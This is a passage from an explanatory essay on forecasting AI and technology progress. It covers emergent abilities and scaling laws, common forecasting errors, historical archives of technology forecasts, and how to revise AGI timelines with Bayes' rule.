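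Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of such skills, which they named "emergent abilities" because they are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and much more computing power. Some methods were also emergent. For instance, asking for step-by-step answers helped on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more, so experiments on small models would have given a forecaster no reason to expect Minerva's approach to work.

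In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness comes mostly from how researchers mark the answers. A long answer, like a problem with many steps, is right only if every part is right. If it has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

- chance that the whole answer is right = p^L
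- average number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p)

For a five-digit answer, as the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of answers that are completely right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The same improvement looks much less dramatic when measured by the average number of wrong digits, which falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that these models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, both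 of which give no credit for a near miss.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that the loss improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they noted that this did not show when accuracy would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that a measure may be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. If the right answers to a set of four-option questions are evenly spread, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 by the original formula, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a much better score, 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions.

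The argument about marking also doesn't help someone who has to forecast the score itself. If a benchmark gives credit only for complete answers, a jump in the score counts for the forecast, whatever its cause. When the headline score is still close to zero, forecasters should look at a finer measure, such as the number of correct steps.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that luck in training is a further cause. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The probability of success mostly rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one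 model of each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so marking alone could not explain them.

They found the same pattern in a small language model after resetting part of it and retraining it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25%. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times, so it is uncertain how much luck matters there. Where it does, a forecast should have two peaks. If a model has a 30% chance of learning a skill and scoring 80%, and otherwise scores 2%, the average is about 25%, which the model will almost certainly not score.

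### What researchers can predict now

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse. Small changes in the set-up, such as the number of answer options, could turn a clean trend into an irregular one.

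Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, were more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple rule in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls by the same percentage each time computing power doubles. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any used for the fit. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski's team trained all the models in the same way and ignored scores less than five points above chance when fitting the rule, which removes many of the difficult cases.

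Another approach is to replace the simple formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained on the past scores of many public models to predict how scores tend to develop. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve.

Until recently, scores near zero were the hardest case. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes a benchmark gradually easier, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, so that small models that score zero without help begin to get answers right. It then fits one S-shaped curve to computing power and the amount of help together, and uses the curve to predict how a large model will score with no help. A related method, in which a stronger model influences the choice of words, predicted a model's GSM8K score from models trained with at most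 a thousandth of its computing power. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Poor experiments can also hide a real trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their training settings, such as how quickly the parameters change. They found no visible relation between size and loss when they tried 4 settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster should not take a ragged curve from a quick experiment as evidence that progress is unpredictable.

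All these methods assume that the larger model will be built much like the smaller ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested what happens when developers can change their methods. They collected scores for thousands of public models and estimated, for each level of computing power, the score that only 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, this limit also fitted the models released in the following quarter. On the hardest MATH problems, the limit kept rising because developers were getting better results from the same computing power.

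The same thing happened with Minerva on a larger scale. A perfect curve fitted to the smaller PaLM models would have predicted PaLM's 8.8%, not Minerva's 50.3%. At the end of 2026, a developer can usually predict the loss of a larger model trained in a familiar way, and often its score on an existing benchmark to within a few points. Nobody can reliably predict when someone will find a much better method, or how well a model will do on tasks nobody has thought to test. The curves also give a score for an amount of computing power, not for a date, so an outsider must still estimate when a company will use that much and publish the result.

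### Errors in the forecasting process

A forecaster who knows all this can still miss because of habits and incentives. Forecasters tend to expect little change, which is right on most short-range questions, and Sempere suspects that they have also adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation. They also tend to spend little time on each question, partly because platforms pay badly and some scoring rules reward answering many questions. Nobody has measured how much this matters for AI, and Samotsvety's forecasters were paid well for their MATH forecast, which was still too low.

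Todd describes a subtler form of caution. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. Being unsure was reasonable, but the midpoint can be the least likely outcome. If the old trend leads to 30% and the new one to 70%, a forecaster who can't choose between them should put probability around both figures rather than concentrate it around 50%.

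Crowd forecasts can lag behind the news even when every active member is well informed. Suppose 60 people have entered forecasts, but 31 of them did so before an important result and have not updated them since. If the old entries are all below 30% and the 29 new ones are all above 60%, the median is below 30%. A participant in Hypermind's contest wondered whether old entries had lowered its forecasts for 2023 in this way. Contest organisers could check by recalculating the median from recent entries alone.

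Hypermind's limit on the width of a distribution probably contributed to the misses as well. While working on the MMLU question, one forecaster wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation, a measure of width). After the results came out, this forecaster estimated about a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside their 90% interval. For MATH, they were 90% sure that the result would still have been above their 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain this forecaster's miss on MMLU, but it explains little of the miss on MATH. Another participant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current record also drew poorly informed forecasters towards it.

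Private results cause a different problem, because the forecaster is trying to predict something that has already happened. The participant who knew GPT-4's MMLU score months early withdrew from that question. Some readers thought insiders should bet on what they know, to make the forecasts more accurate. Others replied that this would break the insiders' promises of confidentiality. If insiders withdraw, the crowd loses its best-informed members. The remaining forecasters should allow for the delay between training a model and announcing it. If laboratories typically wait six months, much of what they will publish in the next six months already exists, and "no progress" is less likely than the public record suggests.

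Several causes may contribute to the same miss. These signs help to tell them apart:

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs grew faster than expected | Larger models built in the same way account for the gain | Forecast spending and computing power before the score |
| New methods | Scores rise with the same computing power | Ask what combining recent methods would achieve, and leave room for unknown ones |
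| Neglected benchmark | A public model beats the record as soon as someone tests it | Test the best available models before forecasting |
| Wrong scale | The forecast adds equal points near 0% or 100% | Extrapolate in log-odds and correct for guessing |
| Sudden ability | Small models score near zero, or repeated training gives two groups of scores | Use finer measures or hints, and allow two humps |
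| Expecting little change | Errors in the same direction on many unrelated questions | Give each plausible trend its own probability |
| Stale entries | Recent forecasts differ sharply from old ones | Remove old entries or give them less weight |
| Narrow interface | Many people enter the widest distribution allowed | Let forecasters enter any distribution |
| Private results | The result existed before the forecast | Allow for the delay before laboratories publish |

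## Allowing for forecasts that were too fast

In nearly all the large errors in the vaccine and language-model forecasts, progress came sooner than people expected. But people remember such cases because the outcomes were surprising, and few remember a technology that experts promised for the year 2000 and that still doesn't exist. A forecaster who studied only the vaccine and language-model cases might wrongly decide to expect everything sooner.

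Suppose forecasters expect each of 100 technologies to take ten years. Twenty of them take five years, fifty take ten and thirty take twenty, so the average error is four years. Halving every estimate would raise the average error to seven years, but somebody who reviews only the twenty early arrivals will conclude that forecasters should do so.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how people who think long-range forecasting is possible pick out old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless pick out embarrassing ones. It is fairer to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then score them all. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with questions about AI and other subjects.

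### Hydrogen, carbon capture and solar power

Two of the tournament's climate questions concerned the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts with the results for 2024:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
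| Cost of hydrogen per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ removed from the air per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. Their forecasts for air capture were off by factors of 32 and 60. A forecaster who responded to Minerva's MATH score by expecting faster progress everywhere would have done even worse on these questions.

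The experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Two fields are too few to settle why, but the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and not only because they understood AI better.

The AI and climate questions also measured different things. A benchmark record counts as soon as one laboratory achieves it. The air-capture figure rises only when companies build and run plants, so a working prototype hardly affects it.

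Physical technologies don't always disappoint, however. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with models of the world's energy system and economy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and every one was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The gap becomes enormous over a decade:

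| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Ceiling on all the projections | 6% | 46% |
| Approximate trend over several decades | 10% | 65% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

The teams did not intend their projections as forecasts, but governments used such models to plan climate policy. Many of the models set a "floor" on the cost of solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* also blames outdated data and the models' limits on how fast solar power could spread. Social pressure may also have made experts cautious. One researcher told Quartz that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, which is what happened with solar power.

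Way and colleagues report that a forecast made in 2010 with a simple rule, Wright's law, came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the model projections they examined. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Suppose that percentage is 20%. If production grows by 44% a year, as solar energy did for thirty years, the total doubles about every 1.9 years, and cost falls by about 11% a year.

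*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies with what trend models would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology. One of the researchers cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the six technologies were related and the comparison covered one particular period, so the results amount to fewer than six independent tests.

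Despite these successes, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, according to Way and colleagues. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use in oil fields, and the cost of nuclear power has risen. A trend model has the advantage of predicting steep falls only for technologies whose costs have already fallen steeply. Researchers tested the method by using past data to make about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had implied. The test may favour the method, because technologies that companies abandon early leave no long cost records to test it on.

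### Scoring old forecasts in bulk

Several researchers have scored whole archives of forecasts, which avoids picking examples by their outcomes. One of the oldest such studies, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Specialists in a subject predicted it no better than other people did, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

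The best-known archive is a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, called "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges mark each prediction on a five-point scale. They gave the best marks to predictions such as the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

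Kahn and Wiener also hinted at how confident they were, which is rare in such archives. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, although the wording is ambiguous. A separate list of "less likely" innovations supports this reading, because Kahn and Wiener gave those odds of up to five to one, or 83%. If they gave each item on the main list just 83%, and 45 of the 100 happened, their average Brier score was:

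0.45 × (1 − 0.83)² + 0.55 × 0.83² ≈ 0.39

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. They were badly overconfident, and in the direction of too much change.

The largest project began at the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know how far it could trust technology forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts searched 300 documents and in 2012 reported on 1,055 forecasts they could check. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) reached similar conclusions and also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

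Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for long-term causes, then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. A forecast counted as right if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

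Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a looser rule. They gathered 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A prediction counted as true if the predicted system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country.

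| Archive | Forecasts scored | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions from 1890–1940 | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 35% (37% for technology) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 76%, with part marks |

The shares differ so much mainly because the rules and documents differ. Kott and Perconti checked only whether a technology exists, so one that arrived fifteen years early would still count as a success. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", and their list contains predictions both that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and that they would not. Fye's team and Mullins used the same 30% rule, but their results for long-range forecasts were 14% and about 35%.

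The comparison of methods is also weaker than it looks. In Mullins's study, numerical trend forecasts were right 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16% of the time. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low score may reflect that report rather than experts in general. The expert forecasts also scored below the 21% success rate that the study estimated for random guessing, though not by enough to rule out bad luck. This contradicts the study's conclusion that every method beat random guessing.

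Did the errors run early or late? Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too slow as too fast. But nobody can measure how late an event is until it happens, so their averages leave out everything that never came. After Mullins removed outliers, 58 expert forecasts remained, and 19 of the predicted events had happened. On average, these came 6.3 years before the predicted date, which makes the experts look too cautious. The other 39 had not happened by the time of the study. If one treats each of them as just ten years late, the average becomes:

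(19 × −6.3 + 39 × 10) ÷ 58 ≈ 4.7 years late

The hit rates have the opposite bias. They count an error only when a listed invention fails to appear, so they leave out inventions that no one thought to list. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study. A list made in the 1990s could score 100% and still have missed the most important technology of the next thirty years. The archives therefore show that forecasts are often too fast, but not that they are too fast more often than too slow.

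### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Some promises about AI have also not been met by their deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades public predictions. The website also cites a 2025 projection that the supply will grow by another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage will persist.

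These figures are stronger evidence against Hinton's advice than against his forecast. He forecast how well machines would read scans compared with people, which a count of jobs can't measure. A hospital with a program that finds tumours as well as a radiologist could still need someone to examine unusual cases, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The forecast that failed was a second one, that radiologists' jobs would disappear once machines read scans better.

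Predictions about self-driving cars were wrong more about how widely the cars would be used than about whether they would work. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. But that October Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. A forecast of "driverless taxis by 2020" could therefore count as correct because of one suburban service, even though most people still weren't using driverless taxis five years later.

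The forecasts about radiologists and cars are also cases people remember, and sceptics tend to choose them. AI Forecast Ledger is selective too. Four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 had failed because progress was slower than predicted, but it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a better sample because its writers make predictions each year and later grade all of them. Of 69 predictions for the following year, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The writers grade themselves, so the partial successes deserve some suspicion. They found that their failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United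 States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

### Which technologies run late

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about machines that act on the physical world. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication came true, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time.

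Albright's explanation is that steady trends in the capability and cost of computing were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay warns, from the same list, that looking back at an extraordinary sector like electronics can make change seem faster than it is elsewhere. Somebody in 1966 who projected the then-recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

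Solar panels are physical objects, though, and their costs fell much faster than most experts expected. Unlike nuclear power stations, they are simple, small and nearly identical, so manufacturers make millions of them and improve the process as they go. Builders of a large plant designed for a particular site have far fewer chances to learn. Software is even easier to copy. Once a laboratory has trained a model that can solve a problem, it can run thousands of copies without building a new factory for each.

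A forecaster can use ease of copying even when a technology is too new to have a cost trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much builders must customise it, instead of predicting its cost. Researchers then look up how quickly the costs of technologies with similar ratings have fallen. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. The test used technologies whose histories were already known, so it is less convincing than a forecast made in advance would be.

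Reliability causes a different delay, because the last few percent can take as long as everything before them. Suppose a car completes 99.9% of its trips without a dangerous mistake, but the public will accept only one such mistake in a million trips. The error rate has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten years if engineers halve it every year, even though the car already looks nearly finished. In log-odds, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% is as far as going from 50% to 99.9%. Benchmarks hide this problem, since a model that solves 90% of the questions gets an excellent score however badly it fails on the rest. Even software can be delayed this way, as the disappointing 2022 result on robust image recognition suggests.

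Regulation adds further delay, because someone must produce evidence that the product is safe and a regulator must accept it. A company can set a record on the MATH benchmark without permission, but it usually needs permission to sell a medicine or run driverless taxis, and it may need it again in the next country or city.

The COVID-19 vaccines faced all these obstacles except difficulty in copying, but governments and developers overcame them within a year. A forecaster who identifies an obstacle that usually takes years to overcome therefore needs to find out whether anyone has the money and the motive to remove it.

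## Updating a timeline after a miss

A forecaster who knows why a forecast failed still has to decide how far to move their remaining forecast dates. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. To use it, they need to estimate how likely the outcome was under different views of AI progress. The surveys of AI researchers did not collect these estimates.

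### From a surprise to new odds

The forecaster first lists rival hypotheses about the pace of progress and gives each a prior probability, then estimates how probable the outcome was under each one. To get the new probabilities, the forecaster multiplies the two numbers for each hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is progressing slowly and a 30% chance that it is progressing fast. A benchmark score then turns out to be very high. It had a 5% chance of being that high if progress was slow, and a 35% chance if progress was fast:

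- slow: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- fast: 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105
- new probability of fast progress: 0.105 ÷ (0.035 + 0.105) = 75%

The calculation is easier in odds. Before the result, the odds of fast progress were 3 to 7. The result was seven times as probable if progress was fast, so the likelihood ratio is 7 and the odds become 21 to 7, or 3 to 1.

Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so chances of 0.5% and 3.5% would also have led to 75%, although the score would have felt far more shocking. How shocking a result feels is a poor guide to how much to revise. In the example, the forecaster had given the score a 14% chance overall (0.035 + 0.105), so it didn't count as a miss at the one-in-twenty threshold, but it still justified a large change of mind.

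The two chances are judgements, and hindsight distorts them, so the most trustworthy figures are those that somebody wrote down in advance.

### From the odds to a date

To turn the new odds into a date, the forecaster needs a timeline for the long-range milestone under each hypothesis. The overall timeline is the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Again the numbers are invented:

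| Chance of reaching the milestone by | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 2% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| If progress is fast | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Overall, before the surprise | 7% | 25% | 42% | 59% | 78% |
| Overall, after the surprise | 16% | 48% | 66% | 79% | 91% |

If the probability is spread evenly between the years shown, the median moves from about 2055 to about 2041. The forecaster has only moved weight from one hypothesis to the other, without changing the timeline under either, and still sees a 21% chance of waiting past 2060.

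Reweighting moves the median in this way when one of the hypotheses made the outcome reasonably likely. Sometimes none did. Suppose the score had a 0.5% chance under both. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the odds stay where they were, but the forecaster should suspect that both hypotheses are wrong. One precaution is to reserve some probability, say 5%, for "something I haven't thought of", and to spread it over a wide range of outcomes. If the score had a 10% chance under that heading, its probability rises from 5% to about half:

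0.05 × 0.10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 51%

It is hard to estimate when a milestone would arrive under an unknown hypothesis, so the timeline under that hypothesis is very wide. Including it in the forecast widens the overall range, perhaps with little change in the median. A wider range is also the right response to repeated misses on both sides of the median. If the misses all fall on one side, that is a reason to move the median as well.

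Sempere points out that Bayes' rule describes a perfect reasoner, who, unlike human forecasters, has unlimited memory and computing power and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. But Sempere thinks it would be a mistake to replace probabilities with something like scenario planning, which may rely even more on knowing the shape of events and offer no way to notice when all the scenarios are bad.

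### Counting one cause twice

Suppose that a second benchmark score in the example is also surprisingly high, again with a 5% chance if progress is slow and 35% if it is fast. A forecaster who treats the two scores as independent multiplies the odds by 7 twice:

(3 ÷ 7) × 7 × 7 = 21, or odds of 21 to 1

That is a probability of about 95%, which is far too high if the same new model set both records. After seeing the first score, the forecaster should ask how probable the other record had become under each hypothesis. If a model that good had an 80% chance of setting the other record whether progress was slow or fast, the second record is no evidence either way, and the probability of fast progress stays at 75%. If the chances were 60% under slow progress and 90% under fast, the odds of fast progress rise from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

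Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to move together. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld, which tests simple computer-use tasks, and FrontierMath, which tests very hard mathematics problems, correlate closely with scores on three benchmarks of programming and research skills, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. Five records in a month may therefore be little more reason to revise a timeline than one record.

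Participants in the 2022 tournament recorded their probabilities in advance, which provides real figures for this calculation. The AI experts gave each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. For someone who had trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally, multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view, or more than 98%. Counting the four results as a single typical one gives odds of nearly 3 to 1, or 74%. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth because the four results were so closely related.

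### Revisions that can be predicted

Before the benchmark result came in, the forecaster in the example could have worked out both possible revisions. There was a 14% chance of a very high score, which would raise the probability of fast progress to 75%. Otherwise it would fall to about 22.7%. The average is the probability the forecaster already had:

0.14 × 75% + 0.86 × 22.7% ≈ 30%

This balance, known as conservation of expected evidence, holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. In mathematical terms, a Bayesian's probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value (Pruss, 2023). So a forecaster who can predict a revision should make it at once. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that next year's models will raise your probability of a milestone by 10 points, and a 40% chance that they will lower it by 5. On average you expect a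 rise of 4 points, so you should raise your probability by that much today.

A forecaster's current probability for an event should equal their expected future probability. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied this rule to people who become more worried about AI each time a better model appears, even though they had expected better models. Under the rule, a forecaster should see at most a 50% chance that their probability will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. For example, someone at 10% who saw a 60% chance of reaching 20% would have an expected future probability of at least 12%, so they should not be at 10% now.

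Carlsmith admits to breaking the rule. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying one of the newest still shocked him because he had believed the forecast without really imagining it. He advises picturing the expected system in detail beforehand, and not keeping an old estimate just to be consistent.

Another safeguard is to separate expected news from surprises. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, did this before shortening his timeline by about a year. He counted AI companies' revenue as a surprise because it had grown even faster than he expected. He gave no weight to the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI could complete, because it had continued at the pace he expected. An expected result is still some evidence unless the forecaster was certain of it, but usually not much.

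A probability that drifts steadily for years is not necessarily a mistake. Some people argue that if yours has been rising, you should jump to where the trend is heading. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* objects to this advice, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If a forecaster starts at 30% and the event happens, the probability has to reach 100%, and it will rise gradually if the evidence arrives as a stream of small clues. The rise looks predictable only to someone who already knows the outcome. Better evidence of slow updating would be probabilities that prove too low across many questions, including ones where the event never happened.

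### When the date passes and nothing happens

Waiting also produces a legitimate drift. Pruss discusses a puzzle about a cable engineer who is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. For at least a short while after 8:00 the engineer will not have come, and during that time the chance of an afternoon visit goes up. You can be sure in advance that this will happen. Suppose that the morning ends at noon and that every moment in it is equally likely. If nobody has come by 10:00, half of the morning's 50% has gone, and the probability of an afternoon visit is:

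0.50 ÷ (0.25 + 0.50) = 67%

The probability of an afternoon visit is still 50% on average, because an unlikely large fall balances the likely small rise. There was a 25% chance that the engineer would come by 10:00, which would have cut the probability to zero, and a 75% chance of no visit by then, which would raise it to 67%. The average is therefore 75% of 67%, or 50%.

The same method works for a timeline. The forecaster removes the probability assigned to the years that have passed and rescales the rest. After the surprise in the example, the milestone had a 15.5% chance of arriving by 2030. If 2030 passes without it, the median moves from about 2041 to about 2045. The probability of fast progress falls only from 75% to 71%, because even under fast progress there was an 80% chance that the milestone would not arrive by then. If 2050 also passes without it, the probability of fast progress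 falls to 44%.

Forecasting year after year that a technology is ten years away can be reasonable, though critics often mock it, if the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. With a 7% chance each year, the median remaining wait is always about ten years, however long people have already waited. But the wait is also evidence about the rate. The chance of going ten years without a breakthrough is 48% if the true rate is 7% a year and 82% if it is 2%. After ten such years, a forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two rates should put 63% on the lower one.

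Forecasters can learn little when an early deadline passes without the event happening. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts' view by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.09.

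### How much benchmarks reveal about distant milestones

The table of timelines is based on the assumption that fast progress on benchmarks would bring the long-range milestone much closer. A forecaster who doubts this would write nearly the same timeline for slow and fast progress. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is 25% if benchmark progress is slow and only 35% if it is fast. The surprise then raises the overall chance from 28% to 32.5%, instead of from 42% to 66%. Two forecasters who agree about the benchmark and Bayes' rule can therefore revise their timelines by very different amounts.

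In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues for a small revision to the timeline for automating all work that people can do remotely. No benchmark measures how close AI is to that milestone. Erdil suspects that people with short timelines are extrapolating from their impression of how clever AI is, without knowing how clever it must be to do a whole job.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home, which suggests a worldwide figure of around $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it grew by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between, partly because internet companies' revenue doubled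 every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was roughly 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Other forecasters think that benchmarks, with an allowance for what they leave out, are still the best guide. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI could complete, which was doubling about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability after four years, or between eight and nine doublings. AI might then begin to speed up AI research substantially, which would bring later milestones closer. The forecast includes a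 warning that four years is a long time to extend such a trend.

Erdil doubts the last step in particular. Research involves much more than writing code, and even a huge number of AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of computing power. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration in AI algorithms within a decade without much more computing power, but called the arguments on this point "not very strong".

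In a 2025 forecasting survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. According to Epoch AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, with the later-timeline group ahead by a margin that could easily be chance. If both groups predicted the scores equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and that year's benchmarks gave little reason to favor either group's timeline.

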